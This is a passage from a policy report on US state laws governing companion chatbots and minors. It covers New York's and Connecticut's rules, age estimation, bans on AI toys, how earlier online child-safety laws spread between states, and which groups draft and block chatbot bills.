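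In New York, unlike in California, a company's liability does not depend on whether it took reasonable measures. A feature is unsafe if it generates a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction, so one flattering reply might be a violation. The company's best defence would be that a stray sentence is not a "design feature", the term the law uses. Parents can't waive any of the prohibitions. Only the attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it.

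### A homework tutor in New York

The wording works well enough for a chatbot that poses as a boyfriend but is harder to apply to one that helps a 13-year-old with her homework, as these invented replies show.

| What the tutor does | Feature in question | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "Correct, you remembered to flip the fraction" | Flattery | Allowed, as accurate feedback |
| Writes "You're the smartest student I've ever taught!" | Flattery; professional relationship | Forbidden |
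| Writes "Great work!" about a mediocre essay | Flattery or sycophancy | Uncertain, since the law defines neither word |
| Writes "I prefer your second opening" when the pupil asks which is better | Personal opinion | Probably forbidden, although she asked |
| Writes "You seem frustrated" after five wrong answers | Unprompted remark about emotions | Probably forbidden, unless she had mentioned her feelings |
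| Uses shorter passages because she mentioned her dyslexia last week | Old health information | Probably forbidden |
| Speaks as Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson | Posing as a human character | Forbidden on a literal reading |

Some of these problems are easy to solve. Instead of saying it prefers the second opening, a tutor can say that the second opening states the argument sooner, which is more useful. A school could also buy a tutor confined to algebra and argue that it is exempt because it provides "research or technical assistance", though the law doesn't mention education. But a tutor built on a general-purpose model will often answer a pupil's question about a breakup, and then the exemption no longer applies. California's rule on praise would be easier for the company to follow, because it covers only praise "disproportionate to the context" and requires only reasonable measures.

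New York's memory rule is the most worrying. It bars chatbots from using earlier health information and makes no exception for safety. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been cutting herself, and on Wednesday asks how to get out of swimming lessons. A school counsellor would connect the two, but New York's law appears to forbid the chatbot from doing so. Oregon's crisis protocol requires a stronger response when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, and New York's rule conflicts with that idea, at least when the user expresses them on different days. California's limit on memory expressly exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

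The attorney general can issue regulations to carry out the law. A regulation could define flattery, but it is less clear that it could create an exception for dyslexia or self-harm that the legislature left out. Unless legislators amend the law, a cautious company will probably not keep information about a user's dyslexia or self-harm, even when it should.

### Connecticut's capability test

Connecticut's SB 5, which takes effect in 2027, bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, as Tobey and colleagues explain. Under most other laws, compliance depends on whether the company took reasonable measures to prevent the harm. Connecticut's list of harmful interactions is also longer than other states' and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

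Suppose a company's filters stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to make its chatbot act as a therapist. Under a reasonable-measures rule, that record is a strong defence. In Connecticut, the one attempt that succeeds is evidence that the chatbot is capable of the forbidden behaviour, and once the company knows about it, it would struggle to argue that a repeat was unforeseeable.

A literal reading of the test would bar minors from almost every chatbot built on a large language model, since persistent users can usually get one to break its rules. The law defines a chatbot as any bot that simulates human conversation and interaction, so it probably covers general-purpose assistants unless an exception for business or other narrow uses applies. Judges may soften the test by asking what a chatbot does in ordinary use. If they don't, a company can be confident that it complies only if it excludes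 minors. AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, used a similar test.

The rule also gives companies a reason not to look for problems. California will require them to write down the risks they find, and prosecutors in Connecticut could use that record to show that a harm was foreseeable. A company that tests thoroughly would then be in a worse legal position than one that hardly tests, unless prosecutors and judges count careful testing in its favour.

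### Estimating a user's age

Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages using "commercially reasonable" methods, so a Colorado company must estimate Leah's age even if it never asks her how old she is.

Age-estimation software can use a photograph of the user's face, the account's history or the conversation itself. It produces something like a probability that the user is under 18, and the company decides how high that probability must be before the protections apply. On a hypothetical service with a million adult users and 100,000 minors, software that catches 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors would restrict 90,000 minors and 50,000 adults, and miss 10,000 minors. A lower threshold would catch more minors and restrict more adults.

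The term "commercially reasonable" does not set the threshold. A regulator could ask how often the software is wrong, whether the company tested it on real teenagers, and how an adult can correct a mistake. Without published error rates, two companies could both claim to comply while one protects nearly all of its underage users and the other about half. Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules in August 2026 that may clarify the standard.

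### Shutting minors out

None of the twelve states bans minors from companion chatbots outright. Connecticut comes closest, with a rule that depends on what the chatbot can do. The bills in Maine and Nebraska would have banned companion chatbots for minors, as would the original version of the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress. Nebraska's legislature instead enacted LB 525, which lets minors use companion chatbots but regulates how the chatbots interact with them.

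Unlike New York's list, an exclusion rule doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as flattery. An investigator only has to find out whether a 14-year-old can use the chatbot. But the company must check everyone's age, and legislators must still define which products the rule covers. If they ban "human-like features", they need to say whether a cheerful tone or a first name counts as one. A ban limited to apps sold as companions would again miss general-purpose assistants.

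The exclusion of minors may spread further through company policy than through legislation. Under California's SB 1119, a company that establishes users' ages and admits only adults avoids the risk assessment, time limits, parental controls and audit. It only has to publish a description of how it checks ages. For a small companion app with few teenage customers, closing teenagers' accounts will often be cheaper than rebuilding the product for them.

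### Chatbots in toys

Legislators have been more willing to keep children away from chatbots in toys. California's SB 867, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119, bans until 1 January 2031 the making or selling of any toy that contains a companion chatbot, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes the ban as a four-year moratorium on toys for children under 16. Padilla, who wrote both bills, cites researchers' findings that AI toys will discuss sexually explicit topics in depth.

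New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling toys with built-in chatbots. The law takes effect 90 days after signing, too late for the Christmas season, and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* explains that an interagency task force will study the risks in the meantime. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported that a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys had died and that a federal bill had been introduced by June.

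These bans avoid the hardest problem of the other strict rules, which is proving a user's age, because a talking bear is obviously for children. An inspector can also buy one and test it. California's definition covers a chatbot that can sustain a relationship across several interactions, so a manufacturer might still sell a bear that answers questions and forgets each conversation. The bans also don't stop a parent from handing a child a phone with a chatbot on it. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban would deny children potentially beneficial technology. The expiry dates partly answer that objection, but a temporary ban will produce little evidence about safer toys if no company can sell them.

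### The dispute over strict rules

Supporters of the strict laws argue that warnings leave the dangerous part of the product in place. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said companies offer features that are "dangerous, and even deadly" for children. His organization and New York's attorney general helped develop S 9051. The argument gets some support from the Reddit posters who grew attached to chatbots they knew were artificial, though their posts cannot show that changing the chatbot's behaviour would work.

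Critics object first to vague wording. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are so broad that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Broad terms let a regulator act against manipulative techniques that legislators did not foresee, and regulations can define those terms more precisely. But New York's law takes effect only nine weeks after signing, so companies may have to guess what the terms mean. Since each violation can cost $25,000, they will probably err toward making their chatbots colder. Vague wording also gives companies grounds for a constitutional challenge.

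Age checks mostly reduce the privacy of adults, who must prove they are not children. California has partly adopted the alternative that Ambrose prefers, an age signal from the device. SB 1119 directs companies to look first to the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store supplies, so adults don't have to send ID to every chatbot. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information immediately. These rules protect privacy, though users can't easily confirm the deletion. A device signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered, and it can be wrong when siblings share a tablet.

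The most serious objection to strict rules is that they may take away something useful. In the survey by McBain, Cantor and colleagues, most of the young people who had turned to a chatbot for advice had told no one, and a chatbot's warm reply may have been the only one some of them got. Melinda Person, president of the union New York State United Teachers, takes the opposite view, that children deserve to build human connections "without technology getting in the way". Both views could be right, for different children. The survey does not show what those young people would have done without a chatbot, and neither state's law requires companies to find out.

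Businesses also complain about the cost. According to an analysis of SB 1119 for the California State Assembly, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the duties overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said they would burden startups disproportionately. The final law exempts smaller companies from audits until 2032, but they must still assess risks, enforce the time limits and build parental controls. Larger companies may object less. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), said companies that spend money on protections generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements.

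## How earlier online child-safety rules spread or stopped

Legislators trying to protect children online began with pornography sites, moved on to social media and app stores, and are now targeting chatbots. In 2026 state legislators introduced nearly 300 bills on children's safety online, according to MultiState. Age checks for pornography spread to half the states within four years, while app-store age checks and warning labels for social media have each reached only four states. The histories of these earlier rules give a rough idea of how fast a chatbot rule can spread and what tends to stop one.

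### How a law moves from state to state

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Similar laws do not prove diffusion, because legislators in two states may respond to the same news of a teenager's death with much the same bill without having looked at each other's. Gilardi (2016) therefore separates diffusion, a process, from convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike. Shared wording in two bills is better evidence that one influenced the other than a shared subject is.

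Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, looked for four mechanisms in the antismoking policies of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. Learning is when officials watch how a policy turns out elsewhere. Competition is when a neighbour's policy could shift business between towns, so a town may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town. Imitation is when a city copies a larger one in order to resemble it. Coercion is when a higher government, such as a state, forces a city to act. Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four, and the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others.

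Political scientists have widely accepted roughly this list, though *Theorizing policy diffusion* (Blatter, Portmann and Rausis, 2021) calls it patchy. The categories overlap. For example, a legislator who copies another state's bill after a court has upheld it is learning from the litigation but imitating in every other respect. Only the federal government can coerce states.

To measure such influences, Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought event-history analysis to the study of state policy in a 1990 article on state lotteries. The data have one row for each state in each year, showing whether the state adopted the policy that year and other facts that might matter, such as whether an election was near and how many neighbours already had the policy. A state drops out of the data once it adopts, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. A regression then estimates how much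 each fact raises or lowers the chance of adoption. If only five states have a rule, there are too few adoptions to estimate these effects reliably.

A cruder measure needs only a count of states. The adoption rate, or hazard rate, is

*h* = new adopters in a year / states still without the rule when the year began.

Suppose ten states have some invented rule, forty do not, and *h* is 10%. Four states adopt it in the first year. That leaves 36, so on average 3.6 adopt in the second year and 3.24 in the third, for a total of about 20.8. Each year a fraction 1 − *h* of the remaining states holds out, and after *t* years (1 − *h*)^*t* of them are still holding out. With *A* adopters and *R* remaining states at the start, the expected total is therefore

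*A* + *R*(1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*).

In the example, the total after three years is 10 + 40(1 − 0.9³) = 20.84. At half the adoption rate, it would be 15.7.

The formula wrongly assumes that every remaining state is equally likely to act and that every year is alike. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, for instance, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

### COPPA and its imitators

Congress passed the oldest of these rules, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), in 1998. It requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It covers all fifty states, so it never had to spread from one to another and has no state adoption rate.

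COPPA also survived, unlike much of what Congress passed around the same time. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) notes that courts struck down parts of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 and permanently blocked the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which never took effect. COPPA has faced no significant legal challenge, probably because it restricts what data companies may collect, while the other two laws restricted what people could publish.

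Companies responded to COPPA in a way Congress may not have intended. A service that bars children under 13 doesn't have to ask their parents for consent, which is why 13 became the usual minimum age on social networks and later on chatbots. COPPA applies to services directed to children and to companies that actually know a user is under 13. Washington's chatbot law uses the same two tests with a higher age.

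Congress has not updated COPPA since 1998, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws* (2026), though the Federal Trade Commission has amended the rule that implements it. States have meanwhile extended similar protections to teenagers. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, bars companies from processing the data of users aged 13 to 17 unless the teenager, rather than a parent, gives informed consent or the processing is strictly necessary, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Arkansas extended many of COPPA's protections to teenagers from July 2026. Oregon and New Hampshire went beyond consent and banned the sale of minors' data, according to Mayer Brown's *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026). A federal bill, COPPA 2.0, passed the Senate unanimously in 2026,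 but the House had not passed it by July.

### Age checks for pornography sites

In June 2022 Louisiana passed the first state law requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. The law covers sites where more than a third of the material is harmful to minors. These sites must check government identification or use a commercial method, such as one based on mortgage or employment records. The table combines the passage dates that Lang and colleagues collected with later dates from AVPA's *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by the trade association of companies that sell age checks.

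| Year | States without the rule on 1 January | New adopters | Adoption rate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 2023 | 49 | 7 | 14% | 8 |
| 2024 | 42 | 11 | 26% | 19 |
| 2025 | 31 | 6 | 19% | 25 |
| 2026, to September | 25 | 2 | 8% | 27 |

Missouri counts from 2025, when it adopted the requirement by regulation. Its legislature passed a statute the following year.

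Most later age-verification laws closely follow the wording of Louisiana's, according to *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026). Legislators mostly changed the details. Kansas lowered the threshold from a third of a site's material to a quarter of its pages viewed, Alabama added a health warning, and Tennessee made violations a felony. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) compares 25 of the laws and finds that sixteen explicitly accept traditional identification and thirteen accept digital identification. All but Virginia's contain some privacy requirement, and eighteen forbid companies to keep personal information after the check is complete. Louisiana's first law relied on private lawsuits for enforcement, but a second, in 2023, let the attorney general seek up to $5,000 a day.

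Other states could copy the text of Louisiana's law more easily than the age-check system behind it. Lang and colleagues describe Louisiana's checks as the only ones that plausibly kept visitors anonymous, because the state and its vendors told a site only that the visitor was over 18. Elsewhere, sites tended to ask for an uploaded ID or a face scan. Pornhub, the largest pornography site, stayed in Louisiana and used an outside service to check ages, but it blocked everyone in nearly every other state with such a law.

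Pornography age-verification laws were easy to adopt because they had a ready-made text and a narrow target. They have spread mostly in the states that Donald Trump carried in 2024. Of those 31 states, 26 have such a law, while Virginia is the only one of the 19 states Kamala Harris carried that does. From 2023 to 2026, the average adoption rate was about 34% a year in the Trump states and 1% in the Harris states. *Politico* described these as "perhaps the most bipartisan laws in the country", a line that Daily Citizen's *Pornography Age Verification Laws* repeats. That may be true of votes inside legislatures, but not of which states have adopted the laws.

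This also explains why adoption slowed after the Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025, a ruling that should have encouraged other states. Only two joined in 2026, but by then just seven of the states Trump carried still lacked the rule, and two of seven is close to the group's usual rate. In the states he lost, most bills failed to advance. Illinois's stalled in committee, and an attempt to revive one in the Minnesota House failed on a 67–67 vote.

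### Whether the checks changed behaviour

At least nineteen states had passed such laws before Lang and colleagues published their first estimates of the effects, in March 2025. Legislators may have learned from one another that the bills were popular and easy to pass, but they could hardly have learned whether the checks worked.

Lang and colleagues used Google data on how often people in each state searched for certain terms. Comparing Louisiana with, say, Colorado would be unfair, because the two may have been on different paths already. They instead compared Louisiana with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of states without such a law. The method assigns each of those states *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to 1. The analyst chooses them so that searches in the blend track Louisiana's as closely as possible before the law takes effect, then keeps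 the weights fixed and follows both afterwards:

effect = average of (*Y* − Σ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ) over the weeks after the law,

where *Y* is search interest in Louisiana and *Y*ⱼ is search interest in state *j*, both on Google's scale from 0 to 100. To study many states that acted at different times, they used a generalized version, which estimates trends common to the states and how strongly each state follows them.

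In the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than the method predicted. Searches for XVideos, a Czech-owned competitor that ignored the laws, were 48% higher. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose 24%, and searches for "porn" rose 4%. The team registered its hypotheses and method in advance. It then tried other reasonable choices of dates, controls and models, and the resulting 3,200 estimates were consistent. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same main figures.

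Searches are an imperfect stand-in for visits, though the two correlated strongly for both sites. The percentages also have different baselines, so subtracting one from another does not give the change in total viewing. Brown and colleagues came closer to that figure with browsing records from about 550,000 devices between 2022 and 2024. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it was still available. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, the outcome was roughly this:

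| What happened to the time | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed on sites that never complied | 50 |
| Stayed on complying sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from complying sites to ones that did not comply | 10 |
| Left these sites | 10 |

The largest loss came from companies that ignored the law, such as XVideos, which users could keep watching without any workaround. Better age-checking software would not have changed those 50 hours, but lawsuits against the sites might have.

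The panel contained no devices registered to minors, whom the laws are meant to protect. Brown and colleagues found only indirect evidence about them, and it was mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in households with children, where some of the viewers may have been the children. Phoenix Center (2025) argued that minors are especially adept with VPNs, so the laws may obstruct adults more than children, which is plausible but has not been measured.

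The studies are also weaker evidence about age checks than their titles suggest. Pornhub blocked adults as well as minors in most of these states, so both teams mainly measured what happens when a leading company withdraws. Something similar could happen with companion chatbots if the larger companies exclude minors and smaller ones don't. A teenager attached to a particular character might be slower to switch than someone looking for a video, because switching would mean losing the character and its memories.

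### Parental consent and minimum ages for social media

In 2023, Utah became the first state to restrict minors' social media accounts, with two laws that required anyone under 18 to get a parent's consent to open one (Utah House of Representatives, *Utah Leads the Nation on Social Media and Child Safety*, 2026). Arkansas, Louisiana, Ohio and Texas passed consent laws the same year, and Florida, Georgia, Mississippi and Tennessee followed in 2024. The spread nearly stopped in 2025, when eighteen states considered almost thirty such bills and only Nebraska's passed, bringing the total to ten states, according to MultiState (2025).

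States copied the central requirement that companies check ages and ask a parent for consent, but they applied it to different ages. Ohio's law covers children under 16. Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. Virginia, which is not among the ten, let children under 16 open accounts but limited them to an hour a day unless a parent agreed to more. A federal judge blocked that limit in February 2026, which may worry defenders of California's time limits for companion chatbots.

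Litigation is the most likely reason for the slowdown. According to Mayer Brown, courts had blocked six of the ten laws at least in part as of July 2026, and only those of Florida, Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee were free of injunctions. Florida's HB 3 is an especially useful comparison because it contains both age checks for pornography and age limits for social media. A judge blocked the social media half in 2025, though an appeals court later let the state enforce it. The challengers dropped their case against the pornography half. The two halves were treated differently because of the rules themselves, since the legislature, governor and year were the same.

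Some states rewrote their laws in response. Utah replaced its first two laws with two similar ones in 2024. That year, New York and California instead required parental consent for "addictive" feeds, which select posts to suit each user, but left minors free to open accounts. Connecticut and Arkansas passed limits on addictive features in 2025. The restrictions on engagement features in chatbot laws resemble these feed laws more than they resemble Utah's original laws.

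Legislators returned to the subject in 2026. Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors’ Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists eight states with new social media laws, six of them outside the ten. It reports that many of the eight laws require parental consent for teenagers' accounts but does not identify them, so between ten and sixteen states now have consent laws. Interest may have revived because some appeals courts had become more receptive to such laws by then, or because juries had found against Meta and Google in cases about harm to young users.

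Much higher totals usually include other kinds of law. In July, Mayer Brown counted 21 states with social media laws of any kind. AVPA's *State laws for social media* (2026) also lists 21, but its entry for Minnesota is a law on paying children who appear in online videos.

### Age-appropriate design codes

An age-appropriate design code requires companies to consider children's interests when they build a product. California passed the first state version in 2022, modelled on a British code. No other state followed in 2023, but Maryland passed one in 2024, Nebraska and Vermont in 2025, and South Carolina in February 2026. A New Jersey bill had passed both chambers by mid-2026 and was awaiting the governor's decision. Connecticut, Colorado and Montana put comparable duties into general privacy laws, and including them raises the number of states with such laws from five to eight.

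This rule changed more than any other as it spread between states. California's version dealt mainly with personal data and required companies to estimate users' ages. Vermont's requires companies to take reasonable care that a service does not cause minors foreseeable emotional distress or compulsive use. South Carolina dropped the data-protection assessments that were standard in earlier codes and instead required a yearly audit by an independent third party, with the report posted publicly. These audits are more frequent and more public than those in California's new chatbot law. Nebraska's code at first covered only companies earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, but the state removed that condition in 2026.

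Nebraska's path shows that legislators can pass a demanding rule by starting with a narrow version, which meets less resistance, and widening it later. A count of states doesn't show the widening, because Nebraska adds one to the total in 2025 and nothing in 2026, when its law began to matter to most companies.

Court challenges have slowed the spread of the codes too. NetChoice, a trade association of large technology companies, sued over California's code, and parts of it remain blocked four years after passage. Legislators elsewhere who wanted to copy it could not be sure which parts would survive. The codes' duties are also expensive to meet and hard to explain in a sentence, unlike a rule that pornography sites must check ages.

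### Age checks in app stores

App-store laws move the age check from each app to the store that distributes it. The store must verify a user's age category and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys anything in it. Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025. The governors of Texas and Louisiana signed theirs on 27 May and 30 June, according to Orrick's *Texas and Louisiana Join Growing Trend of State Age Verification Laws* (2025). The laws spread quickly at first, though consent laws for social media had reached five states in their first year.

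Only Alabama has since joined Utah, Texas and Louisiana in enacting an app store accountability law, in February 2026. Yet legislators have introduced at least 50 such bills, according to *The ABCs of Age Verification in the United States* (2026) by The App Association, a group of app developers that opposes many of them. Alabama's law draws heavily on the earlier three, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act*. Hales's *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the duties in Utah, Texas and Louisiana as broadly similar, with differences that will affect how companies comply. Alabama's law applies to existing accounts as well as new ones, and Utah has since amended its own to do the same.

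Two of the early adopters then delayed their laws. After an industry group sued, Utah postponed most of its law to May 2027 and removed the state's power to enforce it, leaving enforcement to private lawsuits. Louisiana postponed its law to July 2027. Texas's law took effect in 2026, but only after an appeals court set aside an injunction. Legislators in a fifth state therefore had almost no experience to learn from in the 2026 session, and some reason to wait.

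Some states have chosen a rival design. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating systems to collect a user's age at device setup and send an age signal to apps, but it does not require parental consent for downloads. Colorado and Illinois passed similar laws in 2026, and North Dakota has a narrower version for adult content. California's SB 1119 relies on the device's age signal, so a chatbot rule in one state may depend on a different rule having spread first.

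A federal bill would adopt the app-store version nationwide and override the state laws, according to Loeb & Loeb's *App Store Age Verification Laws Trigger New Federal and State Children’s Privacy* (2025). This would be coercion in Shipan and Volden's sense.

### Warning labels for social media

In 2024 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for social media sites to carry mental health warnings like the ones on cigarettes. Colorado became the first state to require them that year. Seven states introduced bills in 2025, and three of them (Minnesota, California and New York) passed laws, a high success rate for such bills. Inside Privacy's mid-2026 survey mentions no fifth state, only an amendment to New York's law.

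The state laws share the idea of a warning label but differ in its timing and audience. Colorado's warning appears when a user under 18 first opens the platform each day, and again every 30 minutes. Minnesota's label also points users to mental-health resources. California's, due in January 2027, appears after extended use, according to National Law Review's *Where We Stand Social Media Access Laws*. New York requires warnings on platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and the 2026 amendment prescribes their exact wording.

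These social media labels are the closest earlier equivalent of the notices in chatbot laws, but they have not spread easily, even though they are a mild rule. A judge blocked Colorado's in November 2025. The labels make a health claim that companies dispute, whereas nobody disputes that a chatbot is an AI. Legislators may also have concluded that a label was too weak to be worth defending in court.

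### Adoption rates compared

The next table gives the number of states with each rule at the end of each year. The 2026 figures end between July and September, depending on the source. The average rate starts in the calendar year after the first adoption, so it measures how readily other states followed. For example, the pornography rule had 26 later adopters out of 147 yearly chances to adopt (49 + 42 + 31 + 25), or 18%. The last column splits the adopters by which presidential candidate won the state in 2024.

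| Rule | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Average rate per year | Trump / Harris states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pornography age checks | 1 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 27 | 18% | 26 / 1 |
| Social media consent or minimum age | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 10 to 16 | 4 to 9% | 10 / 0, to 2025 |
| Design codes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 or 6 | 2 to 3% | 2 / 3, without New Jersey |
| Design codes and comparable privacy duties | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 or 9 | 4% | 3 / 5, without New Jersey |
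| App-store age checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2% | 4 / 0 |
| Operating-system age signals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4% | 0 / 3 |
| Social media warning labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3% | 0 / 4 |

Only the pornography rule has passed the twenty-state threshold for counting a chatbot rule as having spread. The other state rules fell far short of it, unless most of the 2026 social media laws listed as uncertain turn out to require consent. Several of the laws in the table are blocked, so the number in force is lower.

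The smaller figures are very imprecise. The app-store rate comes from a single adoption among 47 states, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 11% if each state decided independently. But the decisions aren't independent, since the same national groups lobby in many capitals and one court ruling can discourage a dozen legislatures at once. Counting only from a year after the first adoption also raises or lowers some rules' rates. It leaves out the two states that copied Utah's app-store law within months and the four that followed its social media law in 2023.

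The table also omits proposals that no state passed. Their adoption rate is zero, so leaving them out makes the average proposal look more successful than it was.

The last column may matter more than the rates. Most of these rules were adopted almost entirely by states that voted for the same presidential candidate. A rule confined to the 31 states that Trump carried can still reach twenty states, as the pornography checks did, but a rule confined to the 19 that Harris carried cannot. Companion-chatbot laws have already passed in both groups. Of the twelve states that had one in September 2026, Harris had carried eight and Trump four.

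## Who writes the chatbot bills and who blocks them

Ten of the 48 states that had no companion-chatbot law at the start of 2026 passed one that year. This 21% adoption rate is slightly above the 18% average for age checks on pornography sites, but the 21% is based on a single year.

Any one bill was much less likely to succeed. By November, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills, according to Gluck and Fryc. At least fifteen, or about 12%, became law. Eleven were law by August, and California and New York have each enacted two more since. Legislators in the same state often file several competing bills, so most bills fail even where the legislature acts. The fifteen laws come from twelve states. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker kept by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, lists two more laws, both in Tennessee. With those, at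 least thirteen states enacted a chatbot bill in 2026, and about 13% of the bills passed.

### Which bills died

Stricter bills failed more often. Public Citizen distinguishes between bills that protect minors from "extreme harms" and bills aimed at manipulative features. The table combines Public Citizen's data on outcomes up to 23 June with the laws that Hawaii, California and New York enacted later. It leaves out other kinds of bill, pending bills, and bills that legislators merged into another.

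| Public Citizen's grade | Became law | Failed in the legislature | Vetoed | Share that became law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protects minors from extreme harms | 8 | 13 | 1 | 36% |
| Protects minors from some or all manipulative features | 4 | 27 | 0 | 13% |

Twelve of the 27 failed bills in the second row would have let parents override the protections, so that concession was not enough to get them passed. The grades are debatable. Public Citizen puts Connecticut's SB 5 in the first row, although the bill's capability test is among the strictest rules any state has passed. Moving SB 5 to the second row would change the shares to 33% and 16%, still a wide gap.

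Governors block few of these bills. Of the 53 bills on Public Citizen's list that had failed in 2026 by 23 June, 51 died in a legislature, a sponsor withdrew one, and a governor vetoed one. At least seven of the 51 had already passed one chamber, including Utah's HB 438, Maryland's HB 952, and Oklahoma's SB 1521 and HB 3544. Republicans sponsored three of those four. Utah's bill called for hourly break reminders for minors, Maryland's for hourly notices to all users, and Oklahoma's SB 1521 for a notice to minors every 30 minutes. Most of the states that passed laws chose a three-hour interval, but Washington passed an hourly rule, so frequent notices alone don't explain the failures. Federal pressure may have contributed, although MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked Congress not to override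 state child-safety laws.

### Where the text comes from

Public Citizen offers state legislators a model bill and help in passing it. The privacy group EPIC has a rival text, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which treats chatbots as products and says their makers should be responsible for the harm those products cause. More than 70 organizations have endorsed it, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, which compares a harmful chatbot to a car with faulty airbags. But endorsements have not guaranteed passage, and the only bill that Public Citizen classes as a product-liability measure, Illinois's HB 5044, died.

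Common Sense Media's ideas have spread further, although California's governor vetoed the bill that contained them. That bill, AB 1064, took its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's 2025 law, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It added a list of forbidden behaviours, including excessive sycophancy and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails. A year later, New York's S 9051, which Common Sense Media helped develop, included both of those prohibitions and nearly the same exemptions for customer service, internal business tools and technical assistance. Connecticut's capability test also resembles the one in AB 1064.

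Other states have copied smaller parts of SB 243, the law California did enact. SB 243 repeated the three-hour reminder interval in New York's law and added a suggestion to take a break, and Oregon adopted both. Eleven of the twelve states with companion-chatbot laws now use three hours for at least some users. Imitation probably explains this better than learning from results, because the first two laws had been in force only a few months when other legislatures copied the interval.

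Companies also supply bill text. In March 2026, *Six states, one playbook*, an article from the AI-policy news site Transformer, identified bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's SB 1546. Compared with Oregon's bill, they limited the terms on which victims could sue and worded the protections for minors more narrowly. Arizona's protections applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", which would exclude a teenager who used a chatbot without an account. All but Georgia's bill also exempted chatbots built into another service, which could release Google and Meta from the duties.

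Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role. In September, NPR reported that Google had been drafting chatbot laws around the country. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". A company could produce nearly identical clauses in six states just by requesting the same amendments in each.

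All six bills passed their legislatures, though Nebraska's passed only after legislators folded it into LB 525, and five became law. That rate is far higher than the 12% or 13% for chatbot bills in general. The comparison overstates the success of the industry's text, because three of the six had already passed a chamber when the article appeared. The bills also changed before they passed. Colorado's final law, for example, requires companies to estimate users' ages.

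### How one clause changed

Limits on engagement features can become much weaker or stronger from one state to another. In June 2025, California's SB 243 would have stopped companies from using a chatbot to boost user engagement, Axios (2025) reported. By September, legislators had narrowed the bill considerably and it had lost supporters, according to Governing. The version Newsom signed contained no limit on engagement.

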